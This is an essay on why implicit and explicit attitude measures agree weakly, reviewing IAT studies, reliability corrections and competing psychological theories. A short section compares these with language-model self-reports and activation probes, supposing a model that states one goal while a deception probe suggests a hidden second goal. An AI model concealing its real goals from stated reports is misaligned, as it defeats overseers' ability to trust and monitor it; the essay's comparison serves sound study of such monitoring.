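# Weak agreement between implicit and explicit attitude measures, and what it suggests about probes and self-reports of language model goals

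## The two kinds of measure and how weakly they agree

An attitude, in social psychology, is a person's evaluation of something, such as a liking for a politician or a distaste for a soft drink. The obvious way to measure an attitude is to ask the person for a self-report. Since the 1980s psychologists have also used indirect measures, which infer an attitude from how a person performs on a task, such as how quickly she sorts words. The two kinds of measure agree only weakly. People who show a strong preference on one are only slightly more likely than others to show it on the other, and psychologists have disputed what this means for over twenty years. Researchers who study AI language models now find a similar disagreement between a model's stated goals and the goals they infer from its internal computations, so it matters how much of the older dispute applies to language models.

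The field's vocabulary is itself confusing. In their review *Implicit Social Cognition*, Greenwald and Lai (2020) note that some researchers use "implicit" to mean unconscious, some to mean automatic, and many simply to mean "indirectly measured". It helps to distinguish indirect measures, which are a kind of test, from implicit attitudes, which are the separate, automatic attitudes that some theorists think such tests reveal. Whether people have such attitudes is part of the dispute.

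Most indirect measures rely on timing. Morehouse and Banaji (2024) trace them to mental chronometry, the study of the mind through the time people take to process information. In the 1970s experimenters used differences of tens of milliseconds to estimate how strongly two concepts are linked in memory, and others soon used the same methods to measure whether a word or object strikes people as good or bad.

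### A race IAT, step by step

The most widely used indirect measure is the Implicit Association Test (IAT). Greenwald and Lai found it in 767 articles from 2014 to 2018, compared with about 100 for evaluative priming. In evaluative priming, an older method, a face or word appears just before a second word and speeds or slows people's judgement of whether the second word is good or bad. *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the IAT with three experiments. In the third, on race, 26 White students at the University of Washington used two computer keys to sort first names (Latisha, Ebony, Betsy, Katie) and words (lucky, honor, poison, grief).

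| Step | What appears on screen | One key | The other key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Names | Black | White |
| 2 | Words | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
| 3 | Names and words in turn | Black or pleasant | White or unpleasant |
| 4 | Names, with the keys swapped | White | Black |
| 5 | Names and words in turn | White or pleasant | Black or unpleasant |

Only steps 3 and 5 count towards the score. If a student associates White names with pleasant things more strongly than she does Black names, she should find step 5 easy and be slower in step 3, where she has to give one response to two categories that do not go together for her. Half of the students did the two pairings in the opposite order, because whichever pairing comes first tends to look somewhat easier. On average, the students responded 179 milliseconds faster when White names shared a key with pleasant words. For comparison, correct responses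 in a later online IAT about presidential candidates averaged 790 milliseconds.

That online sample comes from Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, who also devised the scoring method now in common use. A raw difference in milliseconds favours slow people: in the candidate data, the slowest responders showed an average effect about six times that of the fastest, though nobody supposes that their preferences were six times as strong. The newer score, called D, divides by each person's own variability:

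D = (mean time in one pairing − mean time in the other) ÷ standard deviation of all the times in both

If someone averages 900 milliseconds in one pairing and 750 in the other, and her times have a standard deviation of 300, her D is 150 ÷ 300, or 0.5. A D of zero would mean she was equally fast in both. With D, the ratio between the slowest and fastest responders fell from six to about 1.4. The standard procedure now has seven blocks because it splits each combined task into a short practice block and a longer test block. The score averages the D from the practice blocks and the D from the test blocks.

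The self-reports in the race experiment were much simpler. Students marked how warm they felt towards Black people and White people on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 99. They also rated each group on a semantic differential, a set of scales between opposed adjectives such as "good" and "bad" or "honest" and "dishonest". The thermometer showed a preference for White people of about nine degrees, but the semantic differential showed none. Of the 26 students, 19 rated the two groups equally on the adjectives or favoured Black people, but 18 of those 19 had IAT scores favouring White people.

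This is a disagreement about level, which is easy to confuse with a disagreement about ranking. A correlation (r) measures agreement about ranking. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when people who score high on one measure also tend to score high on the other. Two measures can differ in their averages and still rank people in the same order. In the race experiment, the two kinds of measure also agreed only weakly on ranking. The correlation between the IATs and the self-reports averaged .14, whereas the various self-reports of racial attitudes and beliefs correlated about .50 with one another. With 26 people, any single correlation is very imprecise.

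### Some terms of measurement

Psychologists have terms for distinguishing the uninteresting causes a low correlation can have from the interesting ones. The first experiment by Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz illustrates most of these terms. Thirty-two students took one IAT on flowers and insects and another on musical instruments and weapons, then rated all four categories.

If the IAT and self-report both measure liking for flowers over insects, a student's scores on the two should correlate. Such agreement between different measures of the same thing is called convergent validity. Measures of different things should correlate less, which is called discriminant validity. For example, liking flowers over insects need not go with liking musical instruments over weapons. The results showed the opposite pattern, with IAT and self-report on the same topic correlating only .19 on average, while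 the two IATs, on unrelated topics, correlated .58 and the two self-reports .41. Some of what each method measured was therefore probably method variance, meaning systematic differences between people that come from the kind of test and not from the attitude. A large IAT effect may partly reflect trouble with switching between tasks, for example, and a high rating may partly reflect a habit of using the ends of a scale. The experimenters raised another possible cause of the low .19 correlation. Nearly everyone prefers flowers to insects, so there was little real difference between students for either method to detect.

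Reliability is the share of variance in a score that is not random error. Greenwald and Lai pooled hundreds of results and put the IAT's internal consistency, the agreement among parts of a single sitting, at .80, and its agreement between one sitting and the next at .50. The first figure is respectable for a psychological test. The second means that about half of the variance in scores at one sitting does not carry over to the next, either because the test is noisy or because what it measures changes. In either case, IAT scores cannot be expected to correlate very highly with any other measure.

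One remedy is to estimate a latent factor, an unobserved variable inferred from what several measures have in common. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji split each IAT into two parts and estimated one factor from what the parts shared, then estimated a second factor from what two self-report items shared. Random error in one part should not recur in the other, so the correlation between the two factors estimates the correlation between error-free measures. This estimate is normally higher than the raw correlation, and IAT researchers do not always say which of the two they are reporting.

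The best-known high correlation in this literature is .86, between self-report and an IAT on George W. Bush and Al Gore, the candidates in the American election of 2000. Hofmann, Gschwendner and colleagues (2005), in *What moderates implicit–explicit consistency?*, cite this figure, which is the correlation between latent factors. The raw correlation, among some 8,000 respondents, was between .77 and .79 depending on scoring. This is still very high, so the IAT procedure itself doesn't prevent close agreement with what people say. For the race IAT at the same website, the raw correlation was .36 and the latent one .47.

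### How the agreement varies

The standard summary of the evidence is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, by Hofmann, Gawronski, Gschwendner and colleagues (2005), *A meta-analysis on the correlation between the Implicit Association Test and explicit…*. Across 126 studies, they found a mean correlation of .24, which means the two kinds of measure share about 6% of their variance. The review by Hofmann, Gschwendner and colleagues describes this as a corrected correlation, which in meta-analysis usually means it has already been adjusted upwards for random error. If so, correcting it again would be a mistake.

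Identifiable features of the studies accounted for about half of the variation between the correlations. Agreement was higher when people gave their self-reports spontaneously and when the two measures matched in content, as when an IAT and a question compared the same two groups. The result on matching is a reason not to read too much into the mean correlation, because researchers have often paired an IAT with a questionnaire about something broader, such as beliefs about discrimination. The result on spontaneity is less secure. Greenwald and Lai report that three later meta-analyses found no comparable effect of how much people could control their responses, although two of them coded control over a behaviour rather than over the self-report.

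Nosek avoided mismatched measures by using the same two types of measure for every topic. For *Moderators of the Relationship Between Implicit and Explicit Evaluation* (2005), he recruited 6,836 volunteers online, assigned them at random to IATs on 57 pairs of objects, and had them rate both objects in each pair on a thermometer scale from 1 to 9. The average correlation was .36, and 52 of the 57 correlations were positive and statistically significant. The selection below shows the range. A positive average indicates a preference for the first object in the pair.

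| Pair | Average IAT score | Average thermometer difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-choice / pro-life | 0.20 | 1.91 | .70 |
| Gore / Bush | 0.13 | 1.45 | .66 |
| Creationism / evolution | 0.25 | −1.49 | .60 |
| Coke / Pepsi | 0.22 | 0.88 | .54 |
| Cats / dogs | 0.21 | −0.80 | .39 |
| European / African Americans | 0.41 | 0.41 | .33 |
| Young / old people | 0.56 | 0.14 | .26 |
| Rich / poor people | 1.00 | −0.44 | .16 |
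| Thin / fat people | 0.42 | 0.82 | .10 |
| Females / males | 0.61 | 0.40 | −.05 |

In the creationism row, the sample leaned on average towards creationism on the IAT and towards evolution on the thermometer, yet the two measures ranked people in much the same order. The result in the last row is probably an artefact, since some respondents seem to have read the question about warmth towards men and women as being about sexual attraction.

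Nosek used the volunteers' own ratings to test four possible explanations for why agreement was .70 for abortion but only .10 for body weight. Self-presentation, the wish to avoid appearing biased, lowered agreement, as most psychologists would have guessed, but the effect was weak. The other three factors raised agreement. Attitude strength measured how important and familiar the topic was and how often people thought about it. The next factor was whether people saw the two objects as opposites, so that favouring gun rights implies opposing gun control, whereas liking women implies nothing about men. Differences between topics on this rating explained a good deal of the variation in the table. The last factor was distinctiveness, or how far people thought their own view was from the average person's.

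People who saw their views as different from those common in their culture showed more agreement between the IAT and self-report. This is evidence against a common objection to the IAT, that it measures the culture's prevailing views rather than the individual's own, because the objection predicts less agreement among these people. The study was correlational, however, so it does not show what causes what. A strong opinion might become automatic through repetition, or an automatic reaction might shape the stated opinion.

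Hofmann, Gschwendner and colleagues give two probable reasons why the meta-analytic correlation of .24 is lower than Nosek's .36. The pooled studies used a more mixed set of self-reports, some of them poorly matched to the IAT, and researchers tend to study topics on which they expect the two measures to disagree. Later estimates are even lower. The most recent of the six that Greenwald and Lai compare, by Kurdi and colleagues in 2018, is .12, but it covers only studies of behaviour between social groups, many of them stigmatised, where agreement is usually poor. Because the correlation varies by topic, .24 is best read as an average over the topics that psychologists happened to choose.

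### Five explanations and three readings

Hofmann, Gawronski and colleagues list five possible reasons for a low correlation. People may be motivated to adjust their answers. They may lack introspective access to what the indirect measure picks up. Answering a question may draw on different information from memory than the sorting task does. The two measures may differ in method, for instance in how specific they are. Or the two things measured may be completely independent. The correlations are almost always positive and sometimes large, which is strong evidence against complete independence. The other four reasons are compatible with one another, and each could partly explain the low correlation.

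Most theorists combine these explanations into one of three readings. The first is that a person can hold two attitudes towards the same thing, one automatic and one that she reports, and each kind of measure detects a different one. The second is that she has a single attitude, and the measures diverge because of random error, differences of method and changes she makes to her answers before giving them. The third is that the mind has two systems that influence each other. One activates associations whether or not the person believes them, and the other works with propositions that she accepts as true. The first and third readings easily explain a man who knows that house spiders are harmless and still flinches at one. An advocate of the second would say that he has one reaction to spiders and overrides it when asked about them.

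### Self-reports and probes of language models

A language model's self-report is its answer to a direct question about its own attitude, state or goal, such as which of two tasks it would rather do or what it is trying to achieve in a conversation. Self-reports are easy to obtain, but training may have shaped them separately from the rest of the model's behaviour. A probe uses the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. A researcher collects activations for examples with known labels, such as honest and dishonest statements, and fits a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum of the numbers with a cut-off, to separate the two sets. The classifier can then score new text for the labelled property without anyone questioning the model.

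Suppose a model says it only wants to help the user, while a probe for deception gives a high score on the same conversation. The model might have a second goal besides the one it states. It might have one goal that the probe or the answer measures badly, perhaps because the probe responds to the topic of the conversation rather than to deception. Or the computations that produce statements about goals might differ from those that guide the model's other behaviour. These possibilities correspond roughly to the three readings of the human data, and, as with the IAT, the disagreement alone does not show which is right.

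## The case for two attitudes

The idea that a person can hold two attitudes towards the same thing came out of research on memory. In 1911 the psychologist Édouard Claparède described a patient with amnesia whom he had pricked with a pin while shaking her hand. The next day she did not remember him, but she pulled her hand away when he held out his, and could not connect this with anything he had done. By the 1980s researchers had found milder effects of the same kind in people with normal memories. Someone who has seen "brawn" in a list is more likely to think of it when asked the next day to complete a word beginning with BRA, even if she no longer recognises it from the list.

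In *The Implicit Revolution* (2017), Greenwald and Banaji trace their work to these experiments. Their earlier paper, *Implicit Social Cognition: Attitudes, Self-Esteem, and Stereotypes* (1995), proposed that attitudes can operate the same way as such memories. It defined implicit attitudes as "introspectively unidentified (or inaccurately identified) traces of past experience" that lead to favourable or unfavourable feelings, thoughts or actions towards something.

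The words in brackets make this definition broader than it looks. Greenwald and Banaji give the example of a student who remembers earning a high grade in a course but may not suspect that the grade affects what she writes in the course evaluation. She therefore has an implicit attitude by their definition, even if she knows that she liked the course.

Much of their evidence was of this kind. In one study, people interviewed by phone on sunny days rated their lives more highly than people interviewed on rainy days, but the difference disappeared if the interviewer asked about the weather first. In another, students who had watched a teacher behave coldly believed that his accent and mannerisms had made them like him less. In fact, their dislike of him had affected how they judged his accent and mannerisms, since students who saw the same teacher behave warmly found those traits attractive.

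For Greenwald and Banaji, the critical sign of an implicit attitude was that its effect could shrink or vanish once people noticed the cause. They found disagreement between direct and indirect measures especially interesting but did not require it, so a weak correlation was never the main ground for their theory. The theory gave psychologists a new reason to use indirect measures. Researchers had valued them mainly as a way around dishonest or self-conscious answers, but if people cannot identify their implicit attitudes, even honest answers will miss them. Such measures were rare at the time. Greenwald and Banaji checked 47 attitude studies from 1989 and found that all of them used direct measures and only six also used an indirect one. They conceded that nobody yet had a way to measure how individuals differ in their implicit attitudes. The IAT was designed to do this three years later.

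The IAT brought the theory to the public in a simpler and stronger form. In Harvard Magazine's *Stealthy Attitudes* (2002), Banaji said of people who report no racial preference, "They truly believe that their attitude is neutral." The magazine described the IAT as a test that uncovers a second attitude buried in the unconscious. This version contains two claims with different evidence for each: that people have a second attitude, and that they are unaware of it.

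### An old attitude beneath a new one

Wilson, Lindsey and Schooler argued in 2000 that a person who changes their mind can end up with two attitudes, because the old one can stay in memory and the new one merely overrides it. Most theories assume that the new attitude replaces the old one. Suppose a woman grows up in a family that looks down on a neighbouring people and later rejects that view. Her old negative attitude is still automatic, while her new positive one takes some effort to retrieve. Which one she endorses at a given moment depends on whether she has the mental capacity to retrieve the newer attitude, and on whether it then overrides the older one. If she is tired or in a hurry, she may endorse the older one.

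Other psychologists have since proposed their own versions. Petty, Briñol and DeMarree (2007), in *The Meta–Cognitive Model (MCM) of Attitudes*, identify three assumptions that many of these versions share. The first is that the mind stores the two attitudes separately. The second is that different processes form them, with the implicit attitude coming from repeated pairing of a thing with something pleasant or unpleasant, and the explicit one from thinking about arguments. The third is that the two operate in different situations, and so rarely at the same time, with the implicit attitude guiding people when they act without much thought. The first assumption is the core of the two-attitudes reading, and someone could accept it while rejecting the other two.

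The best evidence that an old attitude persists would be a dissociation, in which the same experience changes one measure but not the other. Gregg, Seibt and Banaji (2006), in *Easier Done Than Undone*, tested for this in four experiments with imaginary social groups. In the first two, people readily formed an automatic preference for one group over another, whether they learned facts about the groups or merely supposed that one was good and the other bad. In the last two, the experimenters tried to reverse the preferences they had just created. Self-reported preferences reversed easily, but automatic ones did not. Because the groups were imaginary, people had little reason to hide their feelings about them, so dishonest answers are an unlikely explanation.

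The result fits Wilson and colleagues' model well, but it does not require two attitudes. Petty and colleagues suggest that people can store an evaluation together with a "tag" that marks it as false. A person who learns that a group is not bad may keep the link between the group and "bad" and add the tag. An indirect measure would then pick up the link, whereas a direct question gives her time to consult the tag. On this account the old evaluation survives, as it does in the two-attitudes model, but within a single memory structure that also records that she now rejects it.

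### Whether indirect measures agree with one another

If people have a second attitude, different indirect measures of it should correlate with one another, and more strongly than they correlate with self-reports. In the first results, from two unpublished 1999 datasets, the IAT and evaluative priming correlated at only .05 and .06. If both tests measured the same implicit attitude, at least one measured it very badly.

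Cunningham, Preacher and Banaji (2001), in *Implicit Attitude Measures*, suspected that random error was hiding the agreement. They gave 93 students at Ohio State University the same four measures of racial attitudes in four laboratory sessions, two weeks apart. The first was an ordinary IAT with Black and White faces. The second was evaluative priming with a time limit. Students had to classify each word as good or bad between 200 and 600 milliseconds after it appeared. Many answers at that speed are wrong, so the experimenters counted errors instead of timing responses. The third was an IAT with a similar time limit. The fourth, and the only self-report, was the Modern Racism Scale, which asks how far people agree with statements about Black Americans.

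On average, the two kinds of measure disagreed. In the IAT, the students took 744 milliseconds to respond when White faces shared a key with bad words and 613 when the faces shared a key with good words. The other two indirect measures pointed in the same direction. But the students averaged 2.78 on the Modern Racism Scale, which ran from 1 to 6, putting them on the unprejudiced side of the midpoint.

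At first, scores on the same indirect measure in different sessions correlated only .27 on average, and scores on different indirect measures correlated .19. Cunningham and colleagues then estimated a latent factor for each measure from its four sessions and calculated how strongly the factors correlated.

| Scores compared | Average raw correlation | Average correlation between latent factors |
|---|---|---|
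| Two different indirect measures | .19 | .63 |
| An indirect measure and the Modern Racism Scale | .16 | .35 |

A model in which one overall factor accounted for the three indirect factors fitted the data as well as a model with three separate factors. The overall factor correlated .45 with the racism scale, significantly less than the indirect measures correlated with one another. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the three tests detect the same implicit attitude, and that it is related to the explicit attitude but distinct from it.

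Much of this conclusion depends on what Cunningham and colleagues treated as error. Random error within a session explains only a small part of the increase from .19 to .63. The internal consistency of the indirect measures averaged .69, and the standard correction for that amount of error would raise .19 only to about .28. The rest of the increase comes from how the factors were built. Each factor represents what a measure had in common across all four sessions, so it excludes anything that changed between sessions as well as the random error. For the IAT, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the variance that was consistent within sessions lasted from one session to another.

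Removing these changes makes sense if an implicit attitude is an old attitude that stays in memory. But if people's automatic reactions really do vary from week to week, .63 describes only the part of them that stays the same. In the raw scores, the indirect measures agreed with one another hardly better than they agreed with the questionnaire. The gap between .63 and .35 arises because the questionnaire was much steadier, with correlations of about .80 between sessions, so the correction raised its correlations with the indirect measures less than it raised their correlations with one another.

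The study also covered only one topic and used only one self-report measure, so it could not show how much of the separation was due to attitudes and how much to the tests. Two of the three indirect measures were versions of the IAT, and all three used the same faces, so some of their agreement may have come from the procedure. The questionnaire asked participants whether they agreed with statements, not how they felt about Black and White people, and this kind of mismatch is known to lower the correlation with indirect measures.

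### Politics, race and the self

Bar-Anan and Vianello addressed this problem in 2018 with a much larger study of 24,015 people, which used seven indirect measures and covered three topics: politics, race and the self. Covering several topics let them separate attitudes from method variance, because skill at IATs should affect a person's IAT scores on every topic, while an attitude to race should affect only the measures of race. A model with two attitudes per topic, one behind the indirect measures and one behind the self-reports, fitted the data better than a model with one.

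This is the strongest correlational evidence for the two-attitudes reading, though later reanalyses have disputed it. The two attitudes were more distinct on some topics than on others. The implicit and explicit factors correlated at .91 for politics, .69 for race and .29 for the self. Squaring these correlations shows that the factors shared about 83% of their variance for politics, 48% for race and 8% for the self.

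For politics, the second attitude adds very little, because anyone who knew a person's explicit attitude without error could predict the implicit one almost perfectly. The two-attitude model could still fit better because, with 24,015 people, even a small departure from a perfect correlation is enough to count against a one-attitude model. Its better fit therefore does not show that people have two political attitudes in any sense that matters for understanding or predicting what they do.

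A defender of two attitudes can correctly reply that a high correlation is compatible with separate storage, since two records of the same experiences would agree. But if both .91 and .29 are compatible with two attitudes, the size of the correlation cannot show how many attitudes there are. Defenders need to specify in advance when the two attitudes should differ.

The model of Wilson and his co-authors predicts that the two attitudes should differ most where many people have changed their minds or have learned to reject what they grew up with. That could explain why agreement is lower for race than for politics, since many people reject racial prejudices they absorbed as children, while fewer reject their own party. It is less clear why agreement is lowest for attitudes toward the self, since most people have not replaced one settled opinion of themselves with another. The indirect measures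 may measure something other than self-esteem, such as how familiar words like "me" and "mine" are, or the self-reports may partly reflect how people wish to appear. The latent correlation cannot show that either factor measures what its name suggests.

The general claim that people have two attitudes is therefore too broad. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that people's automatic evaluations differ from their reported ones on some topics. It is still unclear how many topics show this difference, and why those topics do.

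### Whether people are unaware of the second attitude

The claim that implicit attitudes are unconscious long rested on the same weak correlations. If people answer honestly and their answers still do not match their IAT scores, perhaps they do not know about the attitude that the IAT detects. Hahn and Gawronski (2014), in *Do implicit evaluations reflect unconscious attitudes?*, argue that such a mismatch is a poor test of awareness, because the usual questions ask for people's considered views rather than their immediate reactions. Someone asked how warmly she feels towards a group may notice a moment of unease, decide that it does not represent what she thinks, and leave it out of her answer. Her answer would then differ from her IAT score although she was fully aware of the reaction behind it.

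A better test is to ask people to predict their scores. In 2014, Hahn and his colleagues showed people pictures of five pairs of social groups, asked them to predict how they would do on an IAT about each pair, and then compared each person's five predictions with her five scores. A person counts as accurate if she predicts her strongest preferences on the tests where she later shows them, even if she doesn't know whether her preferences are stronger than other people's.

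Most people predicted their scores fairly accurately. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) pooled 17 exact replications from Canada, the United States and Germany. In every replication, people predicted the pattern of their scores better than chance. After correction, the average correlation between a person's predictions and their scores was .56. It was .61 in laboratory studies but only .37 online, and lower among the general public than among students. Hahn, who led the original study, carried out or closely supervised all 17 replications, so the result still needs more confirmation from independent groups.

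*Further Evidence That People Are Aware of Their Implicit Attitudes* (Andreychik, Conlon and colleagues, 2023) reported that people could also predict their results on two popular indirect measures other than the IAT. *Further Evidence for Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2025) extended the finding across different indirect measures and different ways of asking for the prediction.

### Introspection or inference

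People could predict their scores accurately without looking inward. Anyone who knows which prejudices are common in her society could guess the rough pattern of her own scores, and would be right to the extent that she is typical. *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* (Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn, 2022) provides evidence of this for gender stereotypes. Eighty-six people in Cologne predicted their results on five IATs, which tested, for instance, whether they linked men with mathematics and women with language. Their predictions correlated .63 with their own scores. When the researchers paired each person's scores with the predictions of a randomly chosen participant, the average correlation was still .56.

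Shared knowledge therefore explains most of the accuracy in this study. But the researchers repeated the random pairing 1,000 times, and people's own predictions did better than the other person's every time. In an analysis that included both, a person's own predictions had nearly twice the weight of the other person's (.46 against .25). People seem to know something about their own associations that they could not have worked out from the culture around them, although the advantage is modest.

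The same study helps explain why earlier researchers thought people lacked awareness. When Rahmani Azad and colleagues compared people with one another, as most studies of indirect measures do, predictions and scores correlated only .24. To predict well in this comparison, people have to know how strong their stereotypes are relative to other people's, which they can't learn by introspection alone. This may also partly explain why IATs agree weakly with ordinary self-reports. In this study, ordinary ratings of the stereotypes correlated .52 with IAT scores within each person, although cultural knowledge must have inflated that figure too.

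Making a prediction seems to get people to attend to reactions they would normally ignore or dismiss. People who predicted their IAT scores brought their stated attitudes closer to those scores. Rahmani Azad and colleagues doubt that these people were simply being more honest because they knew a test would follow. In earlier experiments, people who took an IAT without predicting their score knew equally well that it was measuring their biases, but their stated attitudes did not change.

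The most serious challenge to these studies comes from experiments with new attitudes. Morris and Kurdi (2023) had already tested the accuracy of predictions on a large scale in *Awareness of implicit attitudes*. Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris then pointed out that all the existing tests were weak because people were predicting their reactions to groups they already knew a lot about. In *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, they created new attitudes in 4,448 people and pushed the implicit and explicit ones in opposite directions, so that anyone who guessed their implicit attitude from their explicit one would be wrong. Predictions were unrelated to implicit scores in some of the four studies, and in the others they were accurate only among people whose two attitudes agreed.

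*Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined* reports eight experiments of this type with 6,794 people, using both the IAT and evaluative priming. On average, people's predictions went in the direction of their explicit attitudes, which was wrong. The association between prediction and score was .35 among people whose two attitudes agreed, but only .06 among those whose attitudes conflicted. The obvious explanation is that people inferred their implicit attitudes from what they consciously thought.

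These experiments may underestimate what people know about attitudes they have held for years. The manipulation shifted implicit evaluations by only .22 in standardised units, compared with .59 for explicit ones, so participants had little reaction to notice. Rahmani Azad and colleagues point out that whether a mental process becomes conscious depends on the strength of its signal as well as the attention a person pays to it. Someone might miss a faint reaction to a stranger she read about ten minutes ago and still recognise the unease she has felt about spiders since childhood. Even so, the experiments show that accurate predictions about familiar groups are weaker evidence of introspection than they first seemed.

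These experiments cast the most doubt on people's awareness of a second attitude, but they are also among the better evidence that a separate attitude exists. Kurdi and colleagues could test awareness in this way only because they were able to move implicit and explicit measures in opposite directions. This is a clearer dissociation than a low correlation, and neither random error nor a fixed difference between the tests can easily produce it.

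### Two attitudes without the unconscious

The evidence for the original claim about awareness is thin. In *Unawareness of attitudes, their environmental causes, and their behavioral effects*, Gawronski and Corneille (2024) find surprisingly little strong evidence that people are unaware of their attitudes, of what caused them, or of how they affect behaviour. The prediction studies concern only awareness of the attitude itself. A woman who correctly expects to show a preference for White faces may not know which experiences gave it to her, and her attitude would still fit the definition that Greenwald and Banaji gave in 1995. The philosopher Jacob Berger, in *Implicit Attitudes and Awareness*, suggests that people are aware of both implicit and explicit attitudes, but in different ways. If so, people could know about their automatic reactions mostly by inference, much as a friend might.

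Greenwald and Banaji have themselves moved away from the stronger claim. In their 2017 article, they endorse using "implicit" to mean only "indirectly measured", though they admit they sometimes lapse into the other usage. They accept that direct and indirect measures each reflect both conscious and unconscious processes. They also allow that when the two kinds of measure disagree, the self-report may often be the invalid one.

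None of this refutes the claim that there are two attitudes, because a person can have two attitudes and know about both. Wilson and his co-authors' claim requires only that an old attitude persists and that a newer one takes effort to retrieve. The woman who rejected her family's prejudice could be well aware that the old reaction still comes to her first.

The prediction studies count against the assumption that the two attitudes have little to do with each other. In the study of gender stereotypes, ordinary ratings of the stereotypes were almost unrelated to IAT scores once the researchers controlled for people's predictions, and Goedderz and colleagues found the same pattern across the 17 replications. A natural explanation is that people notice their automatic reaction and base their answer partly on it and partly on their values and other beliefs. Rahmani Azad and colleagues argue that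 this is hard to reconcile with two systems that do not interact, especially if one of them is supposed to be unconscious. It is equally compatible with two stored attitudes that influence each other and with a single stored attitude that people adjust before they answer.

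## The case for one attitude measured badly

Even if a person has only one attitude towards something, two measures of it can disagree because at least one of them is poor. The cause may be random error, method variance, or people's habit of adjusting their answers before giving them. Researchers who favour a single attitude disagree about which cause matters most and about whether the self-report or the indirect measure is worse.

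### Random error

Random error pulls correlations towards zero, and a standard formula says by how much:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

The "true" correlation is the one that two error-free measures would show. Suppose the IAT has a reliability of .5, which is the usual correlation between scores when people take it twice, and a self-report has a reliability of .8. If both measured the same attitude, their scores should correlate at about .63, the square root of .5 × .8. Hofmann and colleagues found an average correlation of .24. Dividing .24 by .63 gives a true correlation of only about .38. For random error alone to account for a correlation as low as .24, the IAT's reliability would have to be about .07, far below any of the estimates that Greenwald and Lai report.

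Even the corrected correlation of .38 is on the high side, because the correction counts every change in a person's IAT score between sittings as error. Using the IAT's internal consistency of .80 as its reliability, instead of .5, lowers the corrected correlation to .30. The starting figure of .24 may also already include a correction.

The best data on this come from a study by Onyeador and colleagues, who gave a race IAT and a feeling thermometer to more than 3,000 medical students three times over six years. *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (Schimmack, 2021) reports the correlations. Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist at the University of Toronto Mississauga, is the main recent advocate of the view that the IAT and self-reports measure the same thing. The IAT correlated .37 to .40 with itself across the years, and the thermometer .43 to .52. The IAT correlation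 was no lower over the full six years than over the shorter intervals. This suggests that the stable part of a race IAT score lasts for years and the rest does not carry over from one test to the next.

IAT and thermometer scores from different years correlated about .18. Putting the average retest correlations into the formula raises this to about .42, an estimate of the correlation between the stable parts of the two scores. So the IAT measures something stable that the thermometer mostly doesn't. Schimmack thinks this is method variance. It could also be a stable implicit attitude, and because the students took only one indirect measure, we can't tell from their scores which it is.

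### Method variance

Method variance is harder to deal with than random error because it tends to persist across sittings, so averaging scores from several sittings does not remove it.

A measure's loading on a latent factor is its correlation with that factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the measure's variance that the factor explains. If two measures share only that factor, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings.

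In *The Implicit Association Test at Age 21*, a 2019 preprint, Schimmack reanalyzed the 2001 study by Cunningham and colleagues, which compared three indirect measures of racial attitudes with the Modern Racism Scale. He fitted a model in which one racial attitude underlies all four measures, but a measure can also have stable variance of its own.

| Measure | Average loading on the single attitude | Variance explained |
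|---|---|---|
| IAT with a time limit | .51 | 26% |
| Standard IAT | .47 | 22% |
| Modern Racism Scale | .40 | 16% |
| Evaluative priming | .29 | 8% |

The IAT and the racism scale should then correlate .47 × .40, or .19. Tests that measure a single attitude this poorly would correlate only weakly. The same arithmetic gives an average correlation of about .17 between the racism scale and the three indirect measures, and also about .17 among the indirect measures. Cunningham and colleagues observed .16 and .19. Schimmack estimated the loadings from these same data, so the match does not independently confirm his model, but it shows that one attitude is enough to produce the correlations. His model also fitted about as well as the original one with separate implicit and explicit attitudes.

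Students' scores on the racism scale correlated about .80 from session to session, but the single attitude explains only 16% of their variance. More than 60% of the variance is therefore stable but unrelated to the indirect measures. Schimmack's model treats this as method variance, and some of it probably is, since agreeing with statements about Black Americans partly depends on a person's politics. But a separate explicit attitude would produce the same pattern. With only one self-report in the study, a model with one attitude and a lot of method variance in the questionnaire is statistically almost the same as a model with two attitudes. After the reanalysis, the 2001 study is no longer evidence for two attitudes, but it isn't evidence for one either.

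### Adjusted answers and the MODE model

Russell Fazio, who pioneered evaluative priming as a measure of attitudes, also argues that people have a single attitude, but he attributes most of the distortion to the self-report. His MODE model ("motivation and opportunity as determinants" of how attitudes affect what people do) dates from 1990, before the IAT existed. Fazio and Olson (2003) explain its implications for indirect measures in *Implicit Measures in Social Cognition Research*.

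According to the model, meeting something can automatically bring to mind a person's evaluation of it, which colours how she sees the situation. She may simply act on that impression. Thinking more carefully takes effort, so she will do it only if she has a motive, the time and the mental resources. Fazio and Olson regard answering a question about one's attitude as another such action. The answer comes "downstream" of the automatic evaluation, and people can adjust it before giving it.

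Suppose a man feels uneasy when he sees a Black stranger's face, and a researcher asks him how warmly he feels towards Black people. If he is in a hurry, or sees nothing wrong with his unease, his answer will reflect it. If he wants to avoid prejudice and has time to think, he may give a warmer answer. An indirect measure would pick up the unease either way. He has one attitude, and whether he expresses or hides it depends on his motives and opportunity.

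The two kinds of measure should therefore agree unless motivation and opportunity are both high. This fits the fact that they agree better on presidential candidates than on race. But it would also fit the view that people have two attitudes, if many have come to reject the racial attitudes they grew up with.

More distinctive evidence comes from a questionnaire that Fazio and his colleagues designed to measure people's motivation to control prejudiced reactions. Among people with low motivation, evaluative priming scores predicted answers on the Modern Racism Scale and opinions of a "typical" Black male student. The relationship weakened as motivation rose and reversed among highly motivated people: those with more negative automatic reactions gave more positive judgements. Fazio and Olson suggest that these people overestimate how much their reactions bias them and overcorrect.

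If some people report their automatic reactions and others overcorrect for them, the correlation across the group can be close to zero even though everyone's answer depends on their reaction. Correcting for unreliability would not reveal this dependence, because the correction assumes random error. Two unrelated attitudes would not produce the negative correlation expected among the people who overcorrect.

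Fazio and Olson also doubt that a self-report reveals a second, explicit attitude. People may work out their answer when a questionnaire asks for it, rather than recall one already stored in memory.

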